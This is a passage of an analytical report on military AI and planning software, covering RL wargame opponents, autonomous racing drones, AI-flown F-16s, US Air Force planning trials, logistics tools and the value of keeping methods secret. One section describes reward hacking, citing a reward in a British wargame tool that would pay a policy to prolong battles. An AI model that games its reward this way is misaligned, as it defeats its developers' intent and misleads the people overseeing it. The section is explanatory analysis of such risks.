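Training and testing on the air attack took about sixteen hours on one rented cloud machine with a single graphics processor. After 17,587 episodes, Red won 91 per cent of 200 test battles, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a human user. Red did better while its satellite ground station survived, and the policy learned to send Red's fighters after the aircraft that Blue sent to destroy the station. It also learned to hold back the aircraft that attack air defences until they could all strike together.

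In the coastal scenario, Red won 85 per cent of the time. Training on curiosity and battle rewards together gave results 18 per cent better than battle rewards alone and 14 per cent better than curiosity alone.

It is easy to read too much into the 91 per cent. Blue did not learn in either scenario, and on the coast it followed one fixed plan, so Red had millions of steps to find that plan's weaknesses. A single user's plan is also a weak benchmark. Chance and colleagues add that a real commander might refuse the risks that the policy took. That may not matter much for this tool, since Blue's staff mainly want to find attacks they had not thought of, and they can judge for themselves whether an enemy would take the risk. It would matter much more if Red's own staff meant to carry out the plan.

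The simulator's speed also set limits. The simple simulator ran at 735 steps a second. The detailed wargame ran at 85, with fewer copies in parallel, and required a licence fee. At the slower rate, 40 million steps would have taken about five and a half days. Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND had already described this trade-off in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, which advises developers to balance a simulator's speed against how well what is learned in it transfers to the real world.

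### Racing drones

Drone racing offers a cleaner test of that transfer, because a drone either gets through the gate or hits it. In 2022 a program called Swift became the first to beat champion pilots head to head, and *Nature* published the result in 2023. According to Bahnam and colleagues, Swift flew at up to about 22 metres a second using a stereo camera, but its developers had used motion capture, which tracks a drone with external cameras, to train the part that corrected its position errors. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes another policy that beat three champions after ten minutes of simulated training on a standard workstation. That drone relied on motion capture throughout, which would be hard to use on a battlefield because an enemy is unlikely to let anyone install the cameras.

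The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 banned all such help. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and had to fly two laps through eleven gates. The Delft drone reached 100 kilometres an hour and won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. The organisers' results give no finishing time for any of the three champions, or for the Delft drone in the final, but the drone's best run of 16.56 seconds was more than two seconds faster than any human time listed.

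The Delft team closed much of the gap between simulator and reality by randomly varying the simulated drone's drag, motor strength and other properties during training, in most cases by 40 or 50 per cent, so that the policy had to cope with many variants of the drone. Real completion times then closely matched the simulated average, but crash rates did not, because the simulator did not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Hard turns and vibration also pushed the accelerometers past their limit, and a badly placed cable corrupted up to three quarters of the images in some flights. The team found these faults by flying the drone. After two crashes in four flights, they changed the software to fall back on predicted acceleration whenever the sensor readings became implausible, and the next three flights succeeded.

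The race was probably less significant than Bunker and Bunker (2026) suggest in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, which calls it an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for war. The drone had a map of the gates, its vision relied on the gates being rectangular, and it had no way to avoid other aircraft. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, it flew into one of them.

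A human won the following year. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Minchan Kim of South Korea beat another team's AI drone in January 2026 in the last of nine heats, after the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the losing team said that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could throw the drone off. The team trains with disturbances, she said, but sometimes discovers a problem only after a real flight. The same team's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at about 12 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026).

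Drone racing has moved steadily closer to the defence industry. The Delft control network came from research on landing spacecraft, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the winning AI to its own laboratory. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such fast flight suggests both offensive and defensive military uses, though they hope the main uses will be civilian, such as drones that fly further on one battery. The network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with only about ten thousand weights in total, and runs on the small chip that controls the motors.

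Anduril, a US defence company, has since founded a race of its own, the AI Grand Prix, in which contestants submit software to fly a standard drone. Semafor reported a top prize of $500,000 and a job at Anduril, though a winner from China would not be eligible for the job. About 3,000 teams entered the virtual qualifying rounds, according to Troha (2026), in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*. Neros Technologies supplies the drones. It was also one of the two top scorers in a Pentagon competition for cheap drones, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*.

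In the California semifinal, unlike in the Delft drone's race, nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would be, and speeds were lower as a result. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes a Kazakh team whose drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team flew cautiously, finding one gate at a time, and came ninth of fifteen, which qualified it for the final in Ohio. The Czech team's founders had worked on streaming video games with minimal delay. They realised that drone pilots at the front also needed video with minimal delay, and later that a drone that could fly without a pilot would be even better.

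### Fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has tried something similar with full-sized jets. It converted a two-seat F-16 into a research aircraft, the X-62A, and in 2023 an AI agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that in May 2024 the aircraft carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of another crewed jet.

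In later tests, announced in August 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor pod to make 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a real T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). A month earlier, DARPA (2026) had announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit does not change the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

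Developers of both the racing drone and the AI-flown F-16 train the agent in simulation, connect it to the aircraft's sensors and controls, and then find out in flight what the simulator left out. Terry Wilson, deputy manager of the F-16 programme, describes the task as moving capabilities "out of simulation and into the sky". The two projects differ in how much they publish. For the drone, Bahnam and colleagues give their equations, their reward weights and the range of every random variation. DARPA's announcement about the F-16 describes the switch in the cockpit but not the reward or the simulator, the parts another air force would find hardest to reproduce.

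Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as routine, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. That step may be much harder. The outcome of a close dogfight depends heavily on aerodynamics, which engineers can measure. At long range, it depends more on what each side has detected, what it believes and when it fires. A developer can vary a simulated missile's speed by 40 per cent, just as the Delft team varied drag, but nobody knows what range of enemy tactics to simulate. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the DARPA programme, said that many hard questions remain about how well combat AI would perform and how far to trust it.

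### Plans that are fast but not the best

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) at RAND tested reinforcement learning on routing aircraft through enemy air defences, a task closer to the planning problems of the previous section. Reinforcement learning typically did worse than conventional optimisation. This is expected when the threats are known and don't move, because the task then resembles the safest-route calculation and a solver can search for the best answer directly.

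When a new missile site appears during a flight, a trained policy can produce a new route in seconds rather than minutes, because the slow part, training, is already done. Scholl and colleagues therefore recommend using it for immediate responses that operators review. Even a mediocre suggestion gives the operators time to make a better plan with their usual methods.

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to military communications. *Reinforcement Learning for Military Network Control* comes from DAIS, a US-UK alliance that included Imperial College, Yale, IBM and defence laboratories. It reports that reinforcement learning has advantages over optimisation-based control for networks that several armed forces share and that may suddenly break apart. The work was at an early stage, at level 2 or 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. The summary calls the benefits "unmatched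 by our adversaries", although the researchers had presented some of the techniques at open conferences.

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), also at RAND, considered whether reinforcement learning could support commanders who run whole operations. Larger tasks require more data and simulation, and staff cannot easily check a recommendation when no human could do the whole job. The researchers found published solutions to individual problems but none that covered all of them together, and advised the Pentagon to start with narrow uses.

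### Rewards that a policy can exploit

A policy maximises the reward as written, which may differ from what its developers meant. This can lead to reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour.

The coastal scenario in Red Force Response shows how easily a reward can contain a loophole. A Red unit earned 5 points for an attack, and victory earned 100 points plus one for every step left on the clock. Leaving the discount aside, an extra attack before the win gains 5 points and loses 1, so a force with ammunition to spare would score higher by prolonging the battle. Developers could not tell from a win rate of 85 per cent whether it did so. They have to watch the battles, and Chance and colleagues built playback tools and maps of unit positions that let a user do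 this.

Watching an agent's behaviour helps only if the viewer can recognise bad tactics. Scholl and colleagues warn that people without knowledge of mission planning may not notice undesirable behaviour and so cannot write a reward that prevents it. A general fix does not seem close. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes systematic methods for detecting and reducing reward hacking as still limited.

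For now the Air Force relies on supervision and hard limits to contain errors it cannot rule out. The X-62A followed its agents' commands only within limits users had set, according to *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026), and the converted F-16s carry a pilot who can take over. The next aircraft will be drone wingmen, jets with no cockpit that fly alongside piloted fighters. The Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first ones in June 2026, and *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reported that six other companies would compete to write the software that flies them.

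## What planning and logistics software has done in military tests and operations

Most military planning software works at the pace of staff officers, who decide which forces should go where and how to keep them supplied. This is much slower than a racing drone's policy, which issues hundreds of commands a second. The officers plan in a cycle. If an attack damages an air base, for example, they need to find somewhere else for the aircraft due to land there.

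| Step | In the example | Where software can help |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The commander wants the aircraft ready to fly again by dawn | A language model turns written guidance into limits, such as a latest time |
| Available forces | Staff list the aircraft, their fuel, the open runways and the tankers | Databases supply the figures |
| Candidate plans | Staff draft several ways to share the aircraft among other bases | Optimisation or heuristic search makes the assignments; a language model may write them up |
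| Checks | Staff ask whether the runways are long enough and the fuel will last | Simulators and fixed rules test each plan |
| Human choice | The commander picks a plan | Software ranks and displays the options |
| Replanning | A second base closes | A solver runs again with the new limit, or a trained policy suggests a quick repair |

An army commander usually wants at least three courses of action (plans stating which units do what, where and when), and the staff typically spend two to eight hours working through the details by hand.

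Solvers and language models also fail in different ways. A solver's plan will satisfy every limit that someone has entered, but it may break one that nobody thought to include. A language model can work from ordinary prose, but it may misread the text or produce a false statement that sounds plausible, known as a hallucination.

### DART and the thirty-year payback

The most famous success in this field is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. According to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN Systems and Technology, which helped build DART, work began in early 1990 and the developers demonstrated the idea on 25 July and 3 August, the day after Iraq invaded Kuwait. They installed the first software at US Transportation Command in mid-August, and soon afterwards the project switched to supporting Desert Shield, the movement of American forces to Saudi Arabia.

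DART let planners quickly create, test and change a transport plan. The version in use relied on a simulation of the transport system to analyse each plan. According to BBN, DART helped with "portions" of the operation, and the new workstations were credited with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. The faster analysis is useful when the list of units to move keeps changing, because a plan that takes three days to analyse may be out of date before the analysis is finished.

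DART has also long been said to have repaid thirty years of spending on AI. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, wrote that it had paid back all US government investment in AI research over that period, citing a Commerce Department report of August 1994. That report, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, says only that DART "reportedly" more than offset the money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). It gives no calculation or source for this. It also credits DART with scheduling the transport of all US personnel and materials from Europe to Saudi Arabia, which is more than DART's developer claimed.

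The Commerce report puts the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994, so ARPA's share over thirty years probably came to at least several hundred million dollars. Saving a few planners two days' work at a time could not cover that. Better use of ships and aircraft might have, but showing this would require an estimate of what the move would have cost without DART, which neither document gives. The claim could still be true, but the only measured benefit in these sources is the cut in planning time from three days to one.

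DART was also the start of a research programme that ran until 1998 and cost about $66 million. For the early demonstrations, contractors applied what BBN describes as largely domain-independent AI tools to military problems. The researchers, many of them at universities, lacked military details, so two companies collected databases, documents and sample problems into "domain packages" for them. In an early 1992 demonstration, one program drafted outline plans with a user's help, another expanded them into lists of units and supplies, and DART and a related simulator tested whether transport could move everything in time. According to Tate, participants also pursued civilian applications, including work on oil spills, fires, search and rescue, and manufacturing.

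### The DASH trials of 2025

The US Air Force has published more numbers about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In each one, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools, and military operators try them on simulated problems. Each trial in 2025 dealt with one step of planning.

According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first test, in April, covered which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that the machines made errors about as often as people did, which was "not bad for a week's worth of coding".

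DASH 2, held in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for each target, a task close to the weapon-target assignment problem. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as the people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90 per cent.

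Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of every 300 are not. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take an officer five hours, so in practice the officer would look only at the few the software ranked highest. The quality of the ranking therefore matters far more than the number of solutions, and the Air Force has published no figure for that quality.

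In September Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans were viable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Claude as expecting to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans.

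This is consistent with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, since people also produce plans that would fail. But the mistake is worrying because it is easy to overlook. The plan may have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a suitable warhead, and an officer has to remember the forecast to see the problem. Claude attributed such errors to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to include every relevant factor.

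### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, participants had to produce whole courses of action. Six companies and one military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software generated plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

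These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate its ability, because the top score partly reflects luck. If all seven teams' tools really produced valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would be close to 90 per cent on average. Such luck could not explain a gap of 49 points, but a fair comparison would set the best tool against the best human crew, or the average tool against the average crew. The Air Force has not published the average for the tools.

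The trial's conditions were also difficult for the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial also used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, so the operators could not rely on the figures they knew.

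Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, with spreadsheets of missiles, jammers and their chances of defeating particular targets. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. This preparation is legitimate, and a military user could do it too, but the one-minute figure doesn't include the time it takes. The spreadsheets also supplied chances of success that real planners would have to estimate, so a plan that is valid according to the briefing could still fail because the briefing was wrong.

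Weather caused the infrared error in DASH 2, but DASH 3 tested it only to a limited extent. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves, a practice known as "white carding". This tests whether a crew can replan after being told that an airfield has closed, but it is a much weaker test of whether the software accounts for cloud when nobody mentions it.

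The organisers scored the plans themselves. Readers of the published accounts can't tell what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", how many plans the judges scored, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software, so outsiders can't check the 97 per cent figure. The reported timings are also inconsistent. Ohlund described the software as up to 90 per cent faster, but cutting 90 per cent from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, not less than one. These problems don't suggest bad faith and would be normal in a quick experiment meant to guide purchases.

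The result for people is also less alarming than it looks, because a commander needs only one good plan. If a crew offers three, each with a 48 per cent chance of being valid, and the plans' faults are independent, the chance that at least one is valid is about 86 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because a crew that misremembers a missile's range will repeat the mistake in every plan. The commander also has to recognise which plan is good.

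Even with all these reservations, software could quite plausibly beat people at this task, because combining many tables of figures quickly is hard for a tired officer and easy for a computer. How far the result applies to a real headquarters is much less certain. Jan Frelin of the Swedish Defence Research Agency reviewed NATO and British manuals for military experiments of this general kind. In an abstract in The OR Society's *42nd International Symposium on Military Operational Research* (2025), he concludes that the methods suit the problem but that the manuals oversell what the methods can achieve. Ohlund himself said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

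### Joining the steps together

The Air Force began to connect those steps in May 2026, in a trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH). The trial used tools from different companies in sequence. One recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added supporting forces such as tankers. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes this arrangement as a major breakthrough because it lets the government replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest.

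Joining tools also lets errors accumulate. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncaught, the final result is right about 73 per cent of the time. With 13 steps at 97 per cent each, it is right about 67 per cent of the time. Checks between steps would raise these figures but use up some of the time saved.

The main evidence of MASH's benefit so far comes from an operator, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. Part of the gain could have come from the team's week of practice, or from changes the developers made to the software that week in response to operators' comments. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quoted Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way, though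 early trends matched the previous trials.

Another DASH trial followed in July. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the laboratory's software measured crews in real time, with and without the companies' tools. This is a better design than comparing one week with the next, but the article does not give the measurements. According to Ohlund, the trial focused on game theory and problems with no perfect answer. That brings the trials closer to war, where the enemy reacts, but will make a score like "97 per cent valid" harder to define.

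### Loading, supply and repair

Logistics software has a longer record than battle planning, and some of its results are easier to check. An aircraft's load must balance, for instance, or the aircraft may be unsafe to fly. If item $i$ weighs $w_i$ and sits $d_i$ metres from the front of the hold, the load's centre of gravity has to lie between two limits, $a$ and $b$:

$$a \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i} \;\le\; b$$

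A 10-tonne truck, a 6-tonne trailer and a 4-tonne stack of pallets can be arranged in six ways in places at 4, 9 and 14 metres. If the centre of gravity must lie between 8.4 and 9.6 metres, only two of those arrangements work, both with the truck in the middle. Twelve items can be arranged in twelve places in about 479 million ways. AALPS, the US military's load planner of the early 1990s, let users move cargo icons around a picture of the hold while the program evaluated the shape and weight of each piece. According to the Commerce Department's 1994 assessment, AALPS cut the time needed to prepare and change loads from about a week to about an hour.

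A good algorithm may go unused. In 2008, more than fifteen years after DART, an Air Force scheduler was still editing the previous month's airlift plan by hand.

Wartime supply is harder because planners have to forecast consumption that nobody has seen. NATO analysts usually estimate how much ammunition a force will need either by counting the targets and working out how many rounds each would take, or by assuming a level of effort, expressed as rounds per unit per day. At the OR Society symposium, Glenn Richards and Chris Gray of NATO's communications agency presented a hybrid of the two, which sets the needs of a "standard day" and scales them by the intensity of the mission. They say validated data is scarce, partly because governments are reluctant to release it. If the forecast is half what it should be, an optimiser can distribute the stockpile very well and still leave everyone short.

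At the same symposium, Aidan Lindsay of Britain's Dstl described SUSTAIN, a wargame about supplying the British Army as it tries to double its fighting power by 2027. Analysts use the players' decisions to estimate how much the force would consume and how many supply vehicles it would lose. The results depend on the players and the scenario, but the game includes the risk that enemy attacks will stop supplies from arriving, which the spare-parts models of the 1960s left out.

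In predictive maintenance, mechanics try to replace parts shortly before they fail. A model estimates the probability $p$ of failure in the coming period from sensor readings and repair records. If a planned replacement costs $C_r$ and a failure in service costs $C_f$, early replacement saves money on average when $p\,C_f > C_r$. If a replacement costs $5,000 and a failure costs $50,000, this happens once the risk passes 10 per cent. An airline and an air force can use the same model and rule, but they will set very different values for $C_f$, especially when the air force is in combat.

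Measured gains are scarce in maintenance too. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2022 that the US armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently measure its results. Newer projects use language models to guide repairs rather than predict them. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the US Army uploaded about 1,000 hours of video of people repairing its Infantry Squad Vehicle. The Army wants a model that can talk soldiers through repairs step by step, perhaps using smart glasses. The project was exploratory in 2025.

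### Commercial suppliers, American and Chinese

Armed forces are also buying planning software from commercial AI companies. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge. The project combines language-model agents with simulation to help plan campaigns across a region. Microsoft and Anduril joined as partners, and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to be the first users. The announcement described what the system should do but gave no test results.

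Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. It now combines data from many sources on a map where staff can choose targets and match weapons to them. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025. These contracts show that buyers want the product, but they are weak evidence of how much it improves users' decisions.

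Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Sensors, networks and weapons also changed over those twenty years, so the reduction in staff cannot be attributed to the software alone.

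Evidence from combat is starting to appear. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the combat operation Epic Fury (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). He said the service turned out of necessity to the machine learning tools it had available. A commander's testimony about real operations deserves some weight, but it is hard to know how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool.

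China's military researchers have kept costs down by starting from models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some at the Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's open Llama model. They adapted it with about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small number for a language model. In October 2025 Reuters described work at Xi'an Technological University with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its model weights. The researchers said that their system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that military planners would need 48 hours. Like the 6,000 solutions in DASH 2, this figure measures output, not accuracy.

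Reuters also found about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek. Together with the research papers, these notices show that Chinese military users quickly took up general-purpose models, both foreign and domestic, once the weights were public. They are evidence of experiments and intended purchases, but they do not show that a Chinese headquarters plans better as a result.

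### Speed and over-reliance

Critics of these systems worry that officers will approve plans they have not properly checked. The DASH organisers distinguish two roles for people. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" helps create the options, whereas a human "on the loop" receives options the computer has already sorted and ranked, and makes some final decisions. The trials are moving towards the second role. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted them, said that a human would always make the final decision, but the protection this gives depends on what that person can still notice.

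Better software may make this harder. If 97 per cent of plans are valid and faults are independent, a batch of ten contains at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time. An officer who has just read nine good plans may not look closely at the tenth. Operators trusted the tools more as they got used to them during DASH 3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to regard some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That seems a healthy attitude, but she formed it in a simulation, where approving a bad plan does no harm.

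Supporters reply that people are not a safe alternative. Under pressure, the crews in DASH 3 produced invalid plans about half the time. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the AI-flown F-16, said in July 2026, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The comparison with people is fair but incomplete, because a tired crew makes scattered mistakes, while a tool that does not account for cloud will make the same mistake on the same day in every headquarters that uses it.

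Crews could in principle use the time that planning software saves to check its plans. A crew that received a plan within one minute and spent ten minutes checking it would still finish well before a crew that needed 19 minutes to write its own. But it is doubtful that crews would do this, because the stated purpose of the trials is to decide faster than the enemy. An officer who believes that the other side's software responds in eight seconds will feel pressure to skip the ten-minute check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that commanders will accept faulty advice without question, a risk that depends largely on this pressure.

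The trials could directly measure how often operators approve faulty plans. Organisers could mix plans with known faults, such as using infrared weapons under cloud, with good ones and count how many of the faulty plans operators approve, first with ten minutes to decide and then with one. The figures the Air Force has published so far cover the speed, number and validity of the plans, but not how often people catch the bad ones.

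## How much of a military capability comes from the published method

An air force that wants software to assign interceptors to incoming missiles can take the mathematics from a journal. It also needs figures for how well each interceptor works, connections to radars and launchers, and officers who know when to overrule the program. The system is of little use if any of these parts is missing, so assigning the mathematics a percentage of the capability explains little. A more useful measure of the published method's contribution is what the air force would lose without it, and for how long.

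| Part | In an interceptor planner | What the user could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Column generation, which chooses among groups of weapons | Use an older published method, or rediscover this one |
| Data | Each interceptor's chance of stopping each kind of missile | Guess, and risk a bad plan |
| Simulator | A program that plays out raids to test plans | Rely on live exercises, which are few and expensive |
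| Computing power | An ordinary desktop computer | Use almost any other computer |
| Integration | Links to radars, launchers and displays | Pass recommendations by voice and lose most of the speed |
| Training | Practice in spotting bad recommendations | Accept more errors, or ignore the tool |
| Doctrine | Rules on who may fire and how many interceptors to keep back | Improvise during the raid |

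A small example compares losing the method with losing the data. Two interceptors, A and B, face two missiles. Stopping the first missile is worth 10 points and stopping the second is worth 8. The chances of success are:

| | First missile | Second missile |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Interceptor B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best plan fires A at the second missile and B at the first, for an expected 14.4 points. An officer without an exact method might take the most valuable shot first and then the best one left. That fires A at the first missile and B at the second, for an expected 10.6 points, a loss of 3.8. An exact solver would recommend this same worse plan if somebody had entered B's two figures the wrong way round.

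The first mistake is much easier to repair. The officer's rule needs one more step, which swaps the two targets and keeps the swap if the total rises. Planners have used this kind of heuristic search for decades. In a raid with hundreds of missiles, swapping targets will not always find the best plan, and that shortfall is what planners really lose without the exact method. To correct B's figures, somebody has to fire interceptors at realistic targets or get intelligence about the enemy's missile.

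Red Force Response, the British tool that looks for weaknesses in a commander's plan, probably depended even less on any one method. Its developers took PPO from a free library that also contains other learning algorithms. Without PPO they might have needed more training runs, but they would still have had their simulator and rewards.

### Twelve months of secrecy

The effect of keeping a method secret depends on how soon a user would have had it, or an equal substitute, anyway (its counterfactual availability) and on what else that user is waiting for. In the following two illustrative cases, which use invented numbers, a laboratory withholds a planning method and an army's own researchers rediscover it after 12 months.

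In the first illustration, the army cannot begin integration until it knows the method, perhaps because the method determines which data to collect. Integration takes 36 months, so the army would have had a working system in month 36 if the laboratory had published. Secrecy delays the system by 12 months, to month 48.

In the second case, the army is already building the system around an older method and will finish in month 36. It rediscovers the new method in month 12 and takes three months to fit it. The army still finishes in month 36, so secrecy has not delayed the system.

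One formula covers both cases. Let $D$ be the month in which the army learns the method, $s$ the months of work that cannot start before then, and $R$ the month in which everything else will be ready:

$$\text{month of fielding} = \max(D+s,\; R)$$

With $R=36$ and $D=12$, the army fields its system in month 48 if $s=36$ and in month 36 if $s=3$. Most real projects probably fall between these cases. If the last 30 months of work need the method ($s=30$), the army fields its system in month 42, so secrecy delays it by six months.

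Solvers tend to resemble the second illustration, since a user can install a new version without changing the rest of the system. The US Air Force is trying to make its planning tools interchangeable in the same way, which would make secrecy less effective against a similar system elsewhere. Secrecy does more harm to civilian users, because a parcel company with a working network could adopt the new method at once. Withholding the method would therefore delay the company by nearly the full 12 months, even when the army is not delayed at all.

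### Finding a method again

Kantorovich and Dantzig independently developed much the same mathematics eight years apart. Systematic evidence about rediscovery is harder to find, and the closest is evidence on how much computing power researchers used to invent techniques for training language models.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models with public weights, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, a type of chip that AI companies use for training. The transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, was developed on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Scher (2026), in *Verifying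 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

These figures cover published experiments and leave out failed attempts, which may have used much more computation, although researchers with few chips could also have managed with less. For techniques that needed more than negligible computation, the amount required grew about 2.5 times a year, and on current trends the median technique of 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A group with eight chips would also need the right idea. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development.

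Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found another obstacle. The share of computing power that a method saves can depend on the size of the training run. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured the saving from each. Most saved less than half, whatever the size of the model. But the saving from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated a factor of about 350 for the training runs of 2023.

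They extrapolate a long way from small models, the largest transformer having only 29 million parameters (learned numbers), and the result is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a small laboratory could have invented the transformer without realising how important it was. Scher reports that practitioners also see ideas do well in small experiments and disappoint in large ones. A rival who hears that an idea has worked at scale no longer faces this uncertainty, so keeping a method secret is less useful if its owner advertises the results.

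A rival with few chips might also look for different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have found such improvements because they were scaling up. DeepSeek, which trained its models under US chip controls, is some evidence for this. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model of similar or lower performance, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations are specific to one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software, so a rival might gain little from rediscovering one.

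The obstacle that Gundlach and colleagues describe applies mainly to planning tools that contain a large language model. It matters less for the planning methods described so far. The weapon-assignment programs, Red Force Response and the Delft racing drone all ran on modest hardware, so a rival could test ideas for any of them at full size for very little money.

### What patents show

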